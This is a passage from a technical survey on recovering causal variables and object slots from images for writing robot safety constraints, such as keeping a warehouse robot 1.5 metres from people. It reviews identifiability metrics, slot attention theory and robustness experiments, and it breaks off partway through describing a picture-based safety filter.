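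Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores themselves on artificial encoders of known quality. When the true variables were strongly correlated, MCC came close to 1 even for an encoder that mixed them. We can see why from the rotated coordinate $u_1$. If closeness and vest colour have correlation $\rho$, then $u_1$ has correlation $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with closeness, which is 0.71 when $\rho=0$ but 0.97 when $\rho=0.9$. So if people near the robot nearly always wear orange, a mixture of closeness and colour will seem to measure closeness very well, but it will become unreliable if the vests change.

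Pure noise also scored an MCC of 0.83 when there were only twice as many samples as learned coordinates, because the pairing step selects chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to report a random encoder's score next to their own. The term "MCC" also does not always refer to the same metric. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses it for an average of $R^2$ values, and a linear correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.49.

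*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that is closer to what a rule needs. For a distance estimate, the test would check whether the estimate still depends on vest colour once the true distance and all other true variables are held fixed. Its score, T-MEX, counts how many of these checks give a different result from the one the method is supposed to produce. The score doesn't measure how strong a dependence is, so engineers would still have to determine whether the dependence matters at 1.5 metres.

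The gap between MCC and $R^2$ can be large. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, compared methods on realistic simulated images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refracting. These are the averages over the three scenes:

| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
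| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Contrastive Learning kept nearly all the information but mixed the variables together. This is less of a failure than it looks, because this method and Multiview are only guaranteed to recover blocks of variables. The scenes also broke some of the methods' assumptions. For example, Sufficient Change needs more than the four environments it had, and its MCC rose clearly when the researchers supplied enough. On videos, all five methods the researchers tested had an MCC of about 0.25 or less. Li and colleagues later added contrastive training to two existing methods and reached MCCs of 0.36 and 0.62 on the same benchmark, with $R^2$ values of 0.92 and 0.94.

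### The light tunnel

All of those images came from simulators. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical apparatus instead. Their light tunnel is a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end. The light passes through two polarising filters on rotating frames before it reaches a camera. Other sensors measure the angles of the filters, the current the source draws, and the light at three points.

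The five causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the two filters. The experimenters set all five, so they know the right answers. The physics is simple too. The filters dim the light, and the share that gets through to the camera is proportional to

$$\beta_0+\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the small amount of light that leaks through even when the filters are crossed. The share of light that passes through the filters depends only on the difference between their angles, but reflections off the frames form a ring at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately. Different settings therefore produce different images, as the theorems require.

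The researchers also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to tell whether a method failed because of the real camera or for another reason. They then tested one method from each of three families.

**Interventions.** The method of Buchholz and colleagues needs an intervention on each variable. It received 10,000 images from the undisturbed tunnel and 10,000 from each of five interventions, with inputs drawn from a linear Gaussian model, as the method assumes. On simulated images it did fairly well, with an MCC of 0.891 and a graph distance of 2. On real images the MCC fell to 0.285 and the graph distance rose to 7.6, and five training runs on the same images gave very different graphs.

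Gamella and colleagues blame noise. The lights flicker about 2,000 times a second and the sensors add errors, but the method assumes that the same settings always give the same image. Their explanation is plausible, though the simulator also smooths out some of the fine reflections in the ring, so noise isn't the only difference between the two sets of images.

**Multiple views.** The second method looks for variables that two sets of measurements share. The camera image and the light and current sensors share the three colours, which the method recovered reasonably well. In the researchers' search over training settings, a typical run had an $R^2$ of 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. The image and an angle sensor share one filter angle. That angle should have been easier to recover because the sensor reports it almost directly, but $R^2$ was only about 0.38 for each angle.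 The part of the network that processed the sensor data worked, but the part that processed the image did not find the angle. Results on simulated data were about the same.

The third method, CITRIS, learned from a time sequence of 100,000 measurements. At most steps the experimenters reset one variable at random and told the method which one. CITRIS assigns a group of learned coordinates to each cause. Ideally, each group predicts its own cause with an $R^2$ of 1 and every other cause with an $R^2$ of 0. On real data, the groups predicted their own causes with an average $R^2$ of 0.09, while the highest $R^2$ between a group and a wrong cause was 0.62. On simulated data the figures were 0.12 and 0.64. A rule written over the group for "red" would therefore have had almost no connection to the actual value of red.

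The images contained enough information to recover the causal variables. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the five causes in new images with an $R^2$ of 0.976 on the data from the first two experiments and 0.914 on the data from the third. The multiview method's own image encoder, when trained with labels, recovered the filter angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993.

Gamella and colleagues caution that, because they chose the inputs themselves, their test covers assumptions about how causes produce images but not about how real causes influence one another. They favoured methods with usable public code. They can't tell whether the multiview method and CITRIS failed because of the theory's assumptions or the training process. They consider only failure informative, since a method that succeeds in the tunnel could still fail elsewhere.

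These limits leave the main warning intact. A warehouse has more variables than the tunnel, and its engineers control few of them.

Later papers have used the tunnel for other problems. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how a light sensor responds to the red light from numerical inputs, with the filter angles hidden. Kostin and colleagues tested prediction under distribution shift on tunnel images, using linear models on top of a fixed, pretrained image encoder. Neither tries to recover the five causes from images without labels, so the 2025 failures appear to be unresolved.

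### A robot's joint angles

The most encouraging result comes from the October 2026 paper by Acartürk and colleagues, whose block recovery theorem appeared earlier. They tried to recover the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from greyscale images.

Their first experiment met every assumption of the elementwise theorem for paired hard interventions. They generated 10,000 undisturbed poses and, for every pose, two hard interventions on each joint. Two cameras produced 260,000 images in total. The researchers trained the encoder without joint angles, then used 1,000 labelled poses to convert each learned coordinate into radians. They compared it with RoboPEPP, which first trains on all the images without labels and then learns the angles from a labelled subset. The errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in degrees.

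| Joint | Correlation, no training labels | Error, no training labels | Error, 1% labelled | Error, 5% labelled | Error, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 17° | 21° | 16° | 3° |
| 2 | 0.98 | 7° | 11° | 7° | 2° |
| 3 | 0.63 | 27° | 28° | 21° | 5° |
| 4 | 0.95 | 11° | 13° | 9° | 3° |
| 5 | 0.68 | 25° | 29° | 22° | 6° |
| 6 | 0.88 | 16° | 26° | 16° | 6° |

The average correlation is 0.83, which would be a good MCC in this field. But judging from the correlations and errors, always guessing the average angle would be off by about 34 degrees, so an error of 27 degrees for joint 3 is only a modest improvement. A limit on joint 3 would therefore be close to useless, though one on joint 2 might be workable. Acartürk and colleagues suspect that the two interventions on each of joints 3 and 5 produced images that were too similar, because the networks that had to tell them apart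 did worse on those joints.

The second experiment was closer to real use and broke several assumptions at once:

- The images were frames of continuous video, so neighbouring frames were nearly identical.
- Each environment mainly moved one joint, but the others moved a little too.
- There were no matched pairs of interventions and no undisturbed data, so the researchers compared the first and second halves of each video instead.
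- The encoder had up to 32 coordinates for six angles.

One encoder was trained to concentrate information about the joints in six chosen coordinates out of 32. Those six predicted the joint angles with an $R^2$ of 0.61, compared with 0.23 when the encoder was trained only to reconstruct images. All 32 together reached 0.67. An earlier compression step had already lost some of the information about the joints, since its output predicted the angles with an $R^2$ of only 0.77.

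The method still did something useful outside the conditions its theory covers, but an $R^2$ of 0.61 leaves 39% of the variance unexplained. The figure comes from a single training run and covers all six joints together, so it could hide a problem with a single joint, like the one with joint 3. Because all six joints moved, every true variable belonged to the block, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method would keep a variable like vest colour out of it.

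Acartürk and colleagues also tested the encoders from the first experiment after changing the typical angles of joints 4 and 6. The error for joint 6 rose from 16 to 20 degrees without training labels, and from 16 to 27 degrees for RoboPEPP with 5% of the labels. With all the labels, it rose only from 6 to 8 degrees.

When a white square covered a quarter of each image, however, the encoder trained without labels had a lower error on all six joints than even the fully labelled RoboPEPP. On joint 4, its error was 29 degrees, compared with 79 for RoboPEPP. This is evidence that the unsupervised encoder loses less accuracy when part of the image is hidden, although an error of 29 degrees is barely better than guessing. Making the images 20% darker also noticeably worsened its recovery of joints 5 and 6.

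### Does better recovery make a system more robust?

Early studies gave little reason to expect that disentangled models, in which each learned coordinate follows one property, would be better at handling new combinations of properties. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero and colleagues trained image models on simple shapes, leaving out certain combinations of properties, and then asked the models to reproduce them. More disentangled models did no better, and even giving a model perfectly separated properties as input didn't help much. A blue vest at one metre could be a combination missing from an agent's training data in the same way.

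In 2022, Träuble and colleagues trained 240 representations and more than 10,000 robot policies that used them. They found that the most reliable predictor of a policy's performance under new conditions was how well its representation supported a simple prediction task under those conditions. The equivalent for the warehouse is to measure the distance error on blue vests directly rather than infer it from a recovery score.

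More recent work tests a narrower property, whether the features for one variable stay free of information about another. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, built an artificial dataset of points arranged in the shape of a windmill. A binary variable $A$ determines which blade a point is on, and $B$ determines how far it is from the centre. In ordinary data $B$ always equals $A$, but under an intervention a coin flip sets $B$ instead.

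A network was trained to predict both variables from 40,000 labelled points, 400 of which came from the intervention. It predicted $A$ correctly for 99.97% of new ordinary points but only 58.6% of new points from the intervention, about as well as always guessing the more common value of $A$. The network had used $B$ to predict $A$ because the distance from the centre is simple and the boundary between blades is complicated.

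Of the many networks tested, all those with a large fall in accuracy had features for $A$ and $B$ that depended on each other under the intervention. However, some networks with dependent features lost little accuracy. Independent features therefore look sufficient for robustness in this dataset, but not necessary.

A linear version of the problem explains why ordinary training takes the shortcut. Let $\beta$ be the share of training data from the intervention, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the part of the observation that comes from $A$. The weight that the best-fitting model puts on $B$'s signal when it predicts $A$ contains the factor

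$$(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2 .$$

The weight is zero only if all the data come from the intervention or the direct evidence about $A$ is noiseless. Similarly, if vest colour correlates with distance in the training images, a distance encoder predicts distance better by using colour whenever its other evidence is imperfect, as it always is with a real camera.

Sreekumar and Boddeti's remedy, RepLIn, penalizes dependence between the features for $A$ and $B$ in the interventional data. When 5% of the data came from the intervention, accuracy on interventional points was 59.5% for ordinary training, 71.0% for training that drew equally on observational and interventional data, 79.9% for the best of six other methods, and 86.4% for RepLIn with equal sampling. When only 1% of the data came from the intervention, RepLIn's accuracy was 78.4%.

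This is the best evidence here that separating variables makes predictions more robust. But RepLIn used labels for both variables and information about which one the intervention had changed, so the result doesn't show that unsupervised recovery would bring the same benefit.

### What a few labels buy

In the robot experiment, the method trained without labels beat RoboPEPP, RepLIn's counterpart there, on every joint when RoboPEPP had labels for 1% of the data. It roughly matched RoboPEPP on four joints when RoboPEPP had labels for 5%, or about 6,500 poses. Converting the learned coordinates into angles did require some labels, but 100 poses worked about as well as 1,000. The method therefore suits someone who has plenty of suitable interventions and very few measurements.

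But the interventions often supply the labels anyway. If a volunteer stands at listed distances, the engineers already know the distance in every image. Researchers likewise know the light tunnel's inputs and the joint positions they set on a robot arm. Unsupervised recovery saves more work when people can change a variable but can't measure it, for example by asking everyone in an aisle to step back.

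Labels also fix the scale, which matters for rules about effects. Yao and colleagues note that if a method recovers a variable only up to an unknown non-linear rescaling, estimating an average effect on that variable requires further information. For example, an engineer who wants to know how many metres people retreat when the robot speeds up needs a coordinate in metres.

The light tunnel results support the earlier argument for measured labels, since a small network trained with 5,000 of them recovered what three specialised methods mostly missed. However, the windmill network had a label for every point and still learned the wrong cue, so the engineers' choice of images to label also matters. A few hundred measured distances will help more if they include blue vests at one metre and orange vests at five than if they repeat the combinations the warehouse produces every day.

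## Objects as the variables of a constraint

The warehouse rule applies to every person near the robot, and there may be none or six. So far a single number, the distance to the nearest person, has stood in for all of them. An encoder that outputs this number has to find the people, estimate each distance and pick the smallest, all inside one network that nobody can inspect. An *object-centric* model first divides the scene into a fixed number of vectors called *slots*, ideally one per object. The engineers can then write the rule over the slots $s_1,\dots,s_K$:

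$$\delta(s_k) \ge 1.5 \quad \text{for every } k \text{ with } q(s_k)=1 .$$

Here $q$ is a small network that returns 1 if a slot holds a person, and $\delta$ is another that uses the slot to compute the person's distance. The same two networks process every slot, so the rule works for six people as well as for one, and the engineers can see which slot caused the robot to stop. This depends on each slot holding one object.

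### How slot attention divides an image

Most current models use a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. Slot attention then groups the patches:

1. Draw $K$ starting slots at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread come from training.
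2. Compute a score $M_{ij}$ for how well patch $i$ matches slot $j$.
3. Turn each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: $a_{ij} = e^{M_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{M_{il}}$.
4. For each slot, average the features of all patches, weighted by the slot's share of each patch.
5. Update each slot with a small recurrent network that takes this average as input, and go back to step 2. Three rounds were enough in the paper's experiments.

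Step 3 makes the slots compete for each patch, because one slot's share can grow only if the others' shares shrink. Suppose a patch of orange vest scores 3 with one slot and 1 with another. The first slot gets 88% of the patch. The update then moves that slot closer to the vest's features, and if this raises its score to 5, it gets 98% of the patch in the next round.

Training needs no labels because the system learns by reproducing the original image. A decoder turns each slot into a partial image and a mask, then combines them into a full image. On three sets of synthetic images, the resulting groups of pixels matched the true objects with scores of 98.8%, 91.3% and 99.5%, where 100% is a perfect match and the background is ignored. The number of slots can change after training because they all start from the same distribution.

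### Why a slot is not yet a causal variable

Slots have no fixed identity because they are initialized randomly. Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the final ones in the same way and changes nothing else. Slot 3 may hold a packer in one image and a shelf in the next, so a rule about slot 3 has no stable meaning. The rule above avoids this because it treats all slots alike.

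A slot is also a whole vector, and each of its numbers may mix position, size and vest colour. Changing one number is unlikely to correspond to a single change in the warehouse.

The groups may not match causes, either. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model put a robot arm and its shadow into the same slot. This grouping is sensible for predicting images, because the two move together, but only the arm can hit someone. If $\delta$ read the arm's position from such a slot, moving a lamp could shift the shadow and change the answer even though the arm stayed still.

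### What the theorems guarantee

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved the first identifiability theorem for slots. The theorem requires two assumptions about the function that turns objects into images.

The first, *compositionality*, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when object $k$ changes slightly, then $I_k(z)$ and $I_j(z)$ do not overlap when $k \neq j$.

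The second, *irreducibility*, is that the parts of an object share information. Let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in $S$ with respect to the latent variables. For every way of splitting an object's pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$,

$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1\cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}.$$

If a box has two coordinates and a colour, its left and right halves each respond to all three properties, so each half has rank 3. The whole box also has rank 3, which is less than the sum of the halves' ranks, 6. Two separate boxes have a combined rank of exactly 6, so the condition correctly treats them as two objects.

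Now train an encoder that loses no information, paired with a decoder in which no pixel depends on more than one slot. The theorem says that each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true object:

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k).$$

The proof is a counting argument. If a learned slot produced some pixels of one box and some of another, it would have to duplicate information that is also needed elsewhere. The slots have exactly enough capacity to represent the scene, with no room for duplicates. So either the encoder would lose information or two slots would affect the same pixel, and the assumptions rule out both.

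This result needs no interventions and only one environment, and it allows the objects to depend on one another. The earlier impossibility theorem does not apply because the observation function is restricted. But $h_k$ can mix the properties of a single object in any invertible way, so the theorem separates one person from another but leaves each person's distance mixed with the colour of their vest. For the blue-vest problem, the engineers again have $d+h$ and $d-h$, now with one pair per person.

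The assumptions are also strict. Reflections and translucent objects break compositionality, as do the pixels along the edge where one object hides part of another. The theorem requires each slot to have exactly as many numbers as an object has properties, but practical models usually use more. Brady and colleagues, for example, used slots of 16 numbers when they trained three existing designs on pictures of simple shapes with five properties each. These slots also carried information about other objects, although the decoder presumably ignored it. A slot can therefore contain information about other objects even when its mask looks clean. A distance network trained on such slots might learn to infer a person's position partly from a nearby forklift.

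Later theorems relax some of these conditions. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) extends the approach to objects whose effects on the image interact up to a limited order. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) gives conditions under which the guarantee extends to combinations of objects that never appeared together in training. It requires a suitable decoder and an encoder that stays consistent with it on new combinations. This means that if slots from different scenes are decoded into one image, encoding that image should return the same slots. The guarantee could then cover a person beside a forklift when the training images showed them only separately. It doesn't cover a blue vest at one metre if nobody in training wore blue at that distance, because colour and distance are properties of the same object.

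### What correct objects can and cannot fix

One way to avoid the difficulty of learning slots is to give an agent the objects directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) does this for Atari games, using an existing tool that locates the objects in each frame. Its method, OCCAM, hides everything else. In the "binary mask" version, the agent sees only white boxes on a black background. The paper compares this agent with one that sees the ordinary screen and one that receives a list of object properties such as position and size. All the agents train on the original games and then play altered ones without further training.

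| Game and alteration | Ordinary screen | Binary masks | List of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: fighters change colour | 96 → −2 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball moves away from it | 21 → −4 | 21 → 11 | 21 → −21 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped at the edge | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 0 |
| River Raid: river always straight | 7,849 → 6,689 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 3,934 → 3,063 |

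In Boxing, the new colours hardly affected the object-based agents' performance, while the ordinary agent went from winning easily to losing. This is the blue-vest case with a perfect encoder, and the result is what we would expect from the argument for causal variables.

The other rows show how much that argument leaves out. Earlier work had found that Pong agents watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two move together in the normal game. The agent with the list of objects had the ball's position as a separate input and still lost every point once the opponent behaved differently. As the CoinRun example suggested, a separate variable for the right object doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it.

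In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the agents with object inputs scored nothing when the cars were stopped, even though this change makes the game trivial. A policy can receive correct information about every object and still fail when the objects' behavior changes.

The River Raid result matters more for constraints. The masks removed the river as background, and the agents apparently learned its course by playing. They did much worse than the ordinary agent when the river changed. Many safety rules concern things that an object-centric model may also discard, such as a wet floor, the edge of a loading dock or a line that marks a walkway.

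### Planning with learned slots

In the August 2026 study, Nazirjonov and colleagues tested whether better slots lead to better control. Their main task, PushT, is to push a T-shaped block into a target position. A world model predicts how a sequence of actions will change the slots. The planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted slots are closest to those of the goal image, and samples again around those 30. It repeats this process 30 times.

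They kept the planner and the world model's design fixed and used versions of the slot encoder saved at different points in its training. The success rate correlated at 0.96 with how well the slots separated the objects until slot quality was high, after which better slots helped little. With its best slots, the system succeeded in 84.7% of runs, compared with 74.7% for an older encoder that split objects across slots and mixed them with the background.

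A second task, in which a simulated robot arm moves a small cube, exposed a weakness in the quality score. The score was high from early on because it depended mostly on the large arm and little on the cube. A warehouse model could likewise get a high score by representing shelves and forklifts well, even if it represented a person's hand badly.

The study also tested a training method that an earlier system had introduced as a causal bias. The method hides some slots and trains the model to predict them from the others, to encourage the model to learn how objects interact. With good slots and no separate data on the robot's own position, hiding two slots reduced the success rate from 84.7% to 34.0%. The method helped only when a weak encoder was combined with the position data, so it seems to have compensated for poor slots.

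The researchers then changed the environment and compared the slot model with two others. DINO-WM has no slots but uses similar features from a network pretrained on a large image collection. LeWM learned its whole representation from the task's data.

- When objects changed colour in PushT, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM lost a moderate amount and LeWM collapsed.
- A new background colour caused trouble for all three, and most for LeWM.
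- In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success under every change, including small camera rotations. The camera and background changes brought LeWM close to the 48% that random actions achieve.
- When the pushed block or the pusher had a new shape, every model failed.

A new shape changes how objects push one another as well as how they look. Dividing the world into objects does not protect against this change in how the world works.

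### Object structure or pretraining?

DINO-WM has no slots but shared most of the slot model's robustness, so pretraining looks like the main cause in that study. Robot experiments by another group suggest a larger role for object structure.

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms to imitate demonstrations using different visual inputs. The most useful comparison is between a policy that received the 196 patch features of DINOv2, a pretrained network, and one that received 10 slots computed from the same frozen network. They tested both in the MetaWorld simulator and on four real-world tasks, such as stacking bowls, with 48 real-world trials per condition. A third policy used slots whose attention module was trained on robot videos instead of ordinary photographs.

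| Change | Patches, no slots | Slots from photographs | Slots from robot videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator: extra objects | 39% | 21% | 46% |
| Simulator: new textures | 27% | 48% | 36% |
| Simulator: new lighting | 52% | 71% | 65% |
| Real robot: extra objects | 6% | 27% | 37% |
| Real robot: new textures | 8% | 29% | 44% |

Slots helped in four of the five rows even with the same pretrained network, so pretraining can't fully explain the gain. But the comparison changes more than object structure. The slot module had extra training and passed information from one frame to the next, and a policy may learn more easily from 10 vectors than from 196. A control with 10 vectors that don't correspond to objects would separate these causes.

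The size of the benefit is uncertain too. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, reported an average of 18% for the DINOv2 patches across the three simulated changes. The 2026 paper reports 39%, while the average for slots from photographs stayed at 46%, so the advantage of slots in simulation shrank from 28 points to 7. On real robots, the advantage of slots was large in both studies, although the patch policy in the 2025 study reached only 22% there even under normal conditions.

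I think pretraining accounts for much of the robustness to new colours and textures, and slots probably add some. The engineers can use both, since current slot models run on pretrained features. A bigger limitation is that none of these studies measured how accurately an object's position can be read from its slot after the change, which a distance rule depends on. They all measured whether the robot finished its task.

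### Errors when objects come close

*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) examines the learned representation at the moments that matter most for safety. It introduces DLPWM, a model that describes each object with separate entries for its position in the image, depth, size, transparency and appearance. This is close to what a rule requires, because position already has its own entries in the vector.

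Its image reconstructions were closer to the originals than DreamerV3's on a standard measure of perceived difference (0.064 against 0.096, where lower is better), even for combinations of shape and colour missing from its training data. But it did worse than DreamerV3 when used for control. The robot arm learned to reach for a cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

To find out why, the researchers lined up 39 moments when the arm first touched an object. The entries for the object's position, size and appearance began to shift about ten frames before contact, when the arm was only nearby, although they should have stayed steady until the touch. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that this drift, along with occasional swaps of identity between slots, made the policy unstable. They observed the drift directly, but they trained each model only twice and did not test whether removing the drift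 would help, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

Errors here do the most harm to a constraint because, as calculated earlier, a low average error can hide frequent misses of nearby people.

The researchers propose giving the policy a moving average of each slot alongside its current value, which would smooth out brief disturbances. A safety rule that relied on the average alone would react late. If the average gives each new frame a weight of 0.2, it lags by $(1-0.2)/0.2 = 4$ frames for an object approaching at constant speed. At ten frames a second and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the smoothed distance is 0.8 metres too large, so a person 1 metre away appears to be 1.8 metres away.

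### What "any person" requires

A rule about any person also works only if the model finds every person. Chapin and colleagues traced many of their failures with extra objects to *slot merging*, where features of a new object leak into a slot that already holds something else. They trained a new policy for each number of slots they tried. Success among extra objects rose from 34% with 4 slots to 46% with 10 and 60% with 20. But success in the normal scenes fell from 76% with 10 slots to about 61% with 20, probably because the model split objects into parts and the policy had more vectors to process.

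The two errors affect the distance rule very differently. If two people at 1.2 and 3 metres share a slot, $\delta$ might return an intermediate value such as 2.1, and the robot would keep going. If one person occupies two slots, the rule checks that person twice, which is harmless as long as $q$ detects the closest part. Engineers who care about this constraint should therefore prefer too many slots to too few, even if the robot becomes worse at its job. They could also run two encoders, one for the task and one for the filter. Both errors would affect a rule that limits the number of people in an aisle.

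Identity over time matters as soon as a rule involves speed. Suppose slot 1 holds a person at 2 metres and slot 2 a person at 6, and the slots swap between two frames a tenth of a second apart. The distance rule still gives the same answer. But slot 2 appears to have come 4 metres closer in 0.1 seconds, a speed of 40 m/s, and any rule that estimates stopping distance from that speed will halt the robot unnecessarily. A moving average across the swap would place both people at distances where nobody is standing. A rule with an exception, such as letting one trained technician come closer, could apply the exception to the wrong person.

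Newer encoders reduce the problem by training slots to stay with their objects across frames. Nazirjonov and colleagues used one consistent enough for the planner to compare predicted and goal slots one by one, whereas with the older encoder it had to match the slots for every comparison. In Chapin and colleagues' 2025 study, adding a model of change over time raised the success rate on a real robot arm from 44% to 72% in normal conditions and from 33% to 44% under visual changes. Neither study reports how often identities swap, which anyone writing a rule that depends on identity would need to know.

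### Constraints enforced on slots

Experiments that enforce a safety constraint directly on learned slots are hard to find. The verified monitor described earlier uses object positions, but they come from a detector trained with labels. Hogewind and colleagues predict safety violations from a learned representation, but it describes the whole scene rather than individual objects.

The nearest attempt is STICA, from Nishimoto and Matsubara's *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They tested it on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals or press buttons among obstacles. The benchmark provides both a reward and a safety cost. STICA learned its slots from the robot's camera and earned an average reward of 12.4 across eight tasks, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3. The paper doesn't report the costs because its aim was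 better decision-making rather than safety, so we can't tell from it whether the slots made the robot hit fewer things.

STICA's slot scores would also need to change before anyone used it for a constraint. It gives each slot a "causality" score, which in the paper means how much the agent's decision should depend on that slot, not causation in the sense of interventions. The network that estimates future reward learned to attend only to the goal, with no appreciable attention to the obstacles. That suits an agent trained on reward alone, but a constraint would need scores learned from its own cost, as in the earlier dishwashing example.

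## Connecting a recovered variable to the meaning of a rule

Suppose an encoder has recovered distance and vest colour elementwise, which is the best result the theorems allow. The engineers then have two learned coordinates, $m_1$ and $m_2$, but they can't tell from unlabelled images which one is distance, whether it rises or falls as distance increases, or which of its values corresponds to 1.5 metres. Before they can write the rule, they need *grounding*, which means establishing which learned variable and which of its values the rule's words refer to.

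### What a few labelled cases settle

Suppose somebody has recorded the distance and vest colour for four images:

| Image | Distance | Vest | $m_1$ | $m_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | orange | 0.2 | 3 |
| B | 1 m | blue | 0.9 | 3 |
| C | 3 m | orange | 0.2 | −1 |
| D | 3 m | blue | 0.9 | −1 |

From A to B, only the colour changes, and $m_2$ stays the same. From A to C, only the distance changes, and $m_2$ falls as the distance increases. Large values of $m_2$ therefore correspond to short distances, so the rule has to forbid large values.

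The threshold is harder to set because elementwise recovery allows any invertible curve between distance and $m_2$. A straight line through the four labelled distances puts 1.5 metres at $m_2 = 2$, but $m_2 = 6/d - 3$ fits them equally well. On that curve, a value of 2 means 1.2 metres, so the robot would come 30 centimetres too close to people without breaking the rule as written. A fifth image, of someone standing at exactly 1.5 metres, gives the correct threshold of 1 whatever the shape of the curve.

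Now suppose that only visitors wear blue, and a rope keeps them well away from the robots. Every image the engineers label then resembles A or D, so $m_1 < 0.55$ and $m_2 > 1$ both separate near from far perfectly. A single image like B would help the engineers choose between the two conditions more than ten thousand more labels of the same kind, which would not help at all.

In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) give a similar example of a model that learns "cow" from Swiss photographs and associates the concept with mountains. They also work out how many labels the matching requires. Their method predicts each named concept from all the learned variables at once, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. It then pairs each concept with a different variable to maximize the total weight.

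In the simplest linear case, let $k$ be the number of variables, $\beta$ the true weight, $\sigma$ the noise in the labels and $\delta$ the accepted chance of any wrong pairing. Their theorem then guarantees success with

$$n \ge \frac{256\,c^2\sigma^2}{\beta^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{8\ln(k/\delta)}+8\ln(k/\delta)\Big)$$

labelled examples, where $c$ depends on how strongly the learned variables may correlate. With ten variables, $\delta = 0.05$, noise a tenth the size of the weight and correlations of at most 1 in 28, this comes to about 2,500 labels. A thousand variables would take about 4,500. The proof doesn't cover correlations above about 7%, which vest colour and distance could easily exceed, and if two variables correlate perfectly, no number of labels is enough.

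In practice the method needed far fewer labels and tolerated stronger correlations. On simulated images of objects with varying position, rotation and lighting, the linear version mismatched 34% of the variables with 20 labels, 3% with 100 and none with 1,000. But with 10,000 labels, the matched variables still predicted the true ones with an average $R^2$ of only 0.44, or 0.65 when a neural network replaced the linear fit. Identifying the right variable can thus take far fewer labels than estimating it accurately, and labels can't restore information that the encoder has lost.

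### Naming a concept by sorting data

Engineers can also ground a concept by sorting images into datasets, such as one where someone is near the robot and another where nobody is. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) proves that about $n+2$ such datasets can identify $n$ concepts, regardless of the number of other latent variables, provided that the datasets differ enough. If a thousand variables produce the images and the engineers care about five concepts, they need about seven datasets, whereas recovering every variable would take roughly a thousand.

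This is a large saving for a company with only a few rules. But the concept means whatever the people sorting the images responded to. If they picked out the "near" images by looking for orange, the datasets identify orange rather than nearness.

A related question is whether concepts learned under some conditions still fit under conditions that nobody has observed. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, use a running example in which a condition $a$, such as a season or a shift, changes the distribution of the concepts $c$ by an exponential factor:

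$$p(c \mid a) \propto q(c)\, e^{f(a)\cdot c}.$$

The log-ratio of $p(c \mid a)$ to the density $p(c \mid a_0)$ under a baseline condition $a_0$ is $(f(a)-f(a_0))\cdot c$ plus a constant. Under the paper's assumptions, two models that produce the same images in every observed condition can differ only by a transformation of the concepts that preserves these log-ratios. The models produce the same images under a new condition if and only if the transformation also preserves that condition's log-ratio.

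Suppose the engineers have data from ordinary days, ordinary nights and Christmas days, but not from Christmas nights. If the effects of season and shift on $f$ are additive, the log-ratio for Christmas nights is the sum of two log-ratios the engineers have observed, plus a constant, so the guarantee extends to those nights. If the company staffs them with temporary workers who don't know to step aside for robots, the effects may not be additive, and this argument no longer applies.

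### Using a picture as the constraint

Sometimes it is easiest to specify a hazard by showing it. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, extend the latent safety filter described earlier so that a user can give the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid. The original filter relied on a classifier for one fixed kind of failure. AnySafe measures how similar the current situation is to the picture:

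1. The encoder turns the current view into a latent vector $z$ and the picture into another, $z_c$.
2. A small network, the *projector* $p$, maps both vectors into a space where only the features that matter for failure should count.
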